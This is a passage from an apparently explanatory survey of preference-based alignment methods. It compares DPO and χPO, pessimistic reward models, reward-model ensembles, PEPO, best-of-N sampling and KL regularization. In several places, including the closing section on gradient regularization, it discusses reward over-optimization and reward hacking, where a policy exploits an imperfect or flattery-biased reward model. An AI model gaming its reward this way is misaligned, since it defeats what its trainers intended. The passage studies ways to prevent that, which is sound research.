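| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual DPO setting (first row), the two methods perform about equally. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. But χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so the same $\beta$ regularizes it more strongly, and the lower rows partly compare stronger regularization with weaker. The experiment is better evidence that χPO tolerates bad settings than that it produces better models.

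A later test by another group fits this reading. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own version of χPO and tested it on the same summarization task with a model of the same size. χPO won 39.2% of comparisons with human summaries and DPO won 38.8%. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0.

### Putting the pessimism in the reward model

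Xu and colleagues also question whether a policy needs to stay near the reference at all. Their method, PET, makes the reward model pessimistic and then lets the policy maximize it freely. Like ATAC, it trains a critic against an actor. The critic is the reward model, which is trained to fit the recorded preferences while giving the actor as small an advantage over the reference as possible. The actor draws 64 answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. After training, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm optimizes a policy on the reward model.

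| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model leads to collapse, but the pessimistic one does not. A policy can therefore move far from the reference and still write good summaries. However, the win rate with the pessimistic model is hardly better than that of the ordinary method with a KL penalty. The gain was clearer on film reviews, where PET scored 98.3 and the ordinary method 91.8.

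Pessimism does not correct a wrong reward, such as one learned from raters who favor flattering answers. A limit on the density ratio would still bound the resulting harm, but PET's final policy has no such limit.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty more directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that grows when an answer's internal representation points in directions that are rare among the outputs of the fine-tuned starting model. This penalty substitutes for the $1/\sqrt n$ penalty in settings where no answer recurs.

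Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining their scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the plausible rewards for one answer. If two models rate an answer 0.2 and 1.0, the formula gives 0.52 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.27 for $\beta = 0.1$. It approaches the mean, 0.6, as $\beta$ grows and the worst case, 0.2, as $\beta$ shrinks.

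### When the reference did not write the answers

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model produced the answers people compared. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this is often false. The answers in UltraFeedback, a common dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and developers use them to tune much smaller models. Staying near the reference then no longer means staying near the data. SPIBB has a similar difficulty when nobody knows the baseline's probabilities.

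PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale and weights each answer by the lowest one. If one policy gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.01, the answer counts as unlikely. To sample, PEPO draws an answer from one policy and accepts it more often when the others agree, so sampling takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree.

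Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case of finitely many prompts and answers. It requires the data to cover only one good policy, and it doesn't require knowing where the data came from. They report consistent improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results with 34 billion.

### Choosing among many answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-$N$ sampling, drawing $N$ answers to each prompt and returning the one with the highest estimated reward. As with BCQ's ten candidates, the density ratio is at most the number of draws.

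A larger $N$ makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, but it also loosens the cap. By the chi-squared bound, the reward model's average error on the chosen answer can be up to $\sqrt N$ times its typical error on the reference's answers. If the typical error is 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for 100 candidates and about 0.9 for 8,192. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that performance does deteriorate in this way in some problems.

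Their alternative separates the two roles. It aims to give each answer the density ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,a) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is the exact optimum under a chi-squared penalty, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose four sampled answers have estimated rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and $\beta = 0.2$. Then $\lambda = 0.4$, the ratios are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the method returns the third answer a quarter of the time and the fourth otherwise. Best-of-4 would always return the fourth. Drawing more answers now makes the approximation more accurate without loosening the anchor. Simulating a KL penalty this way could take about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ draws, compared with roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ for chi-squared.

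An experiment compared best-of-$N$ with the chi-squared method on school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%. The comparison favored the chi-squared method because it used the best $\beta$ for each test, while $N$ stayed fixed. Many differences across all tasks were not statistically significant. Pessimism seems to help mainly when the reward model is poor.

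### KL remains the usual anchor

χPO has influenced research more than it has changed common practice. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends it to private and corrupted preference labels, and *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) includes a chi-squared version of DPO among its baselines. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes ordinary DPO as the most widely adopted method of preference-based alignment. The largest developers may do something different from what open research describes.

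In RLHF with a separate reward model, KL regularization is still the standard baseline for new methods. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests two alternatives to a fixed KL penalty: a penalty on large gradients, and a KL penalty whose reference is periodically reset during training. In most cases, training with no regularization improved only modestly on the starting model. With a fixed KL penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.3% to 52.8%. Resetting the reference sometimes did better than keeping it fixed, and with the strongest reward model it slightly outperformed the gradient penalty.
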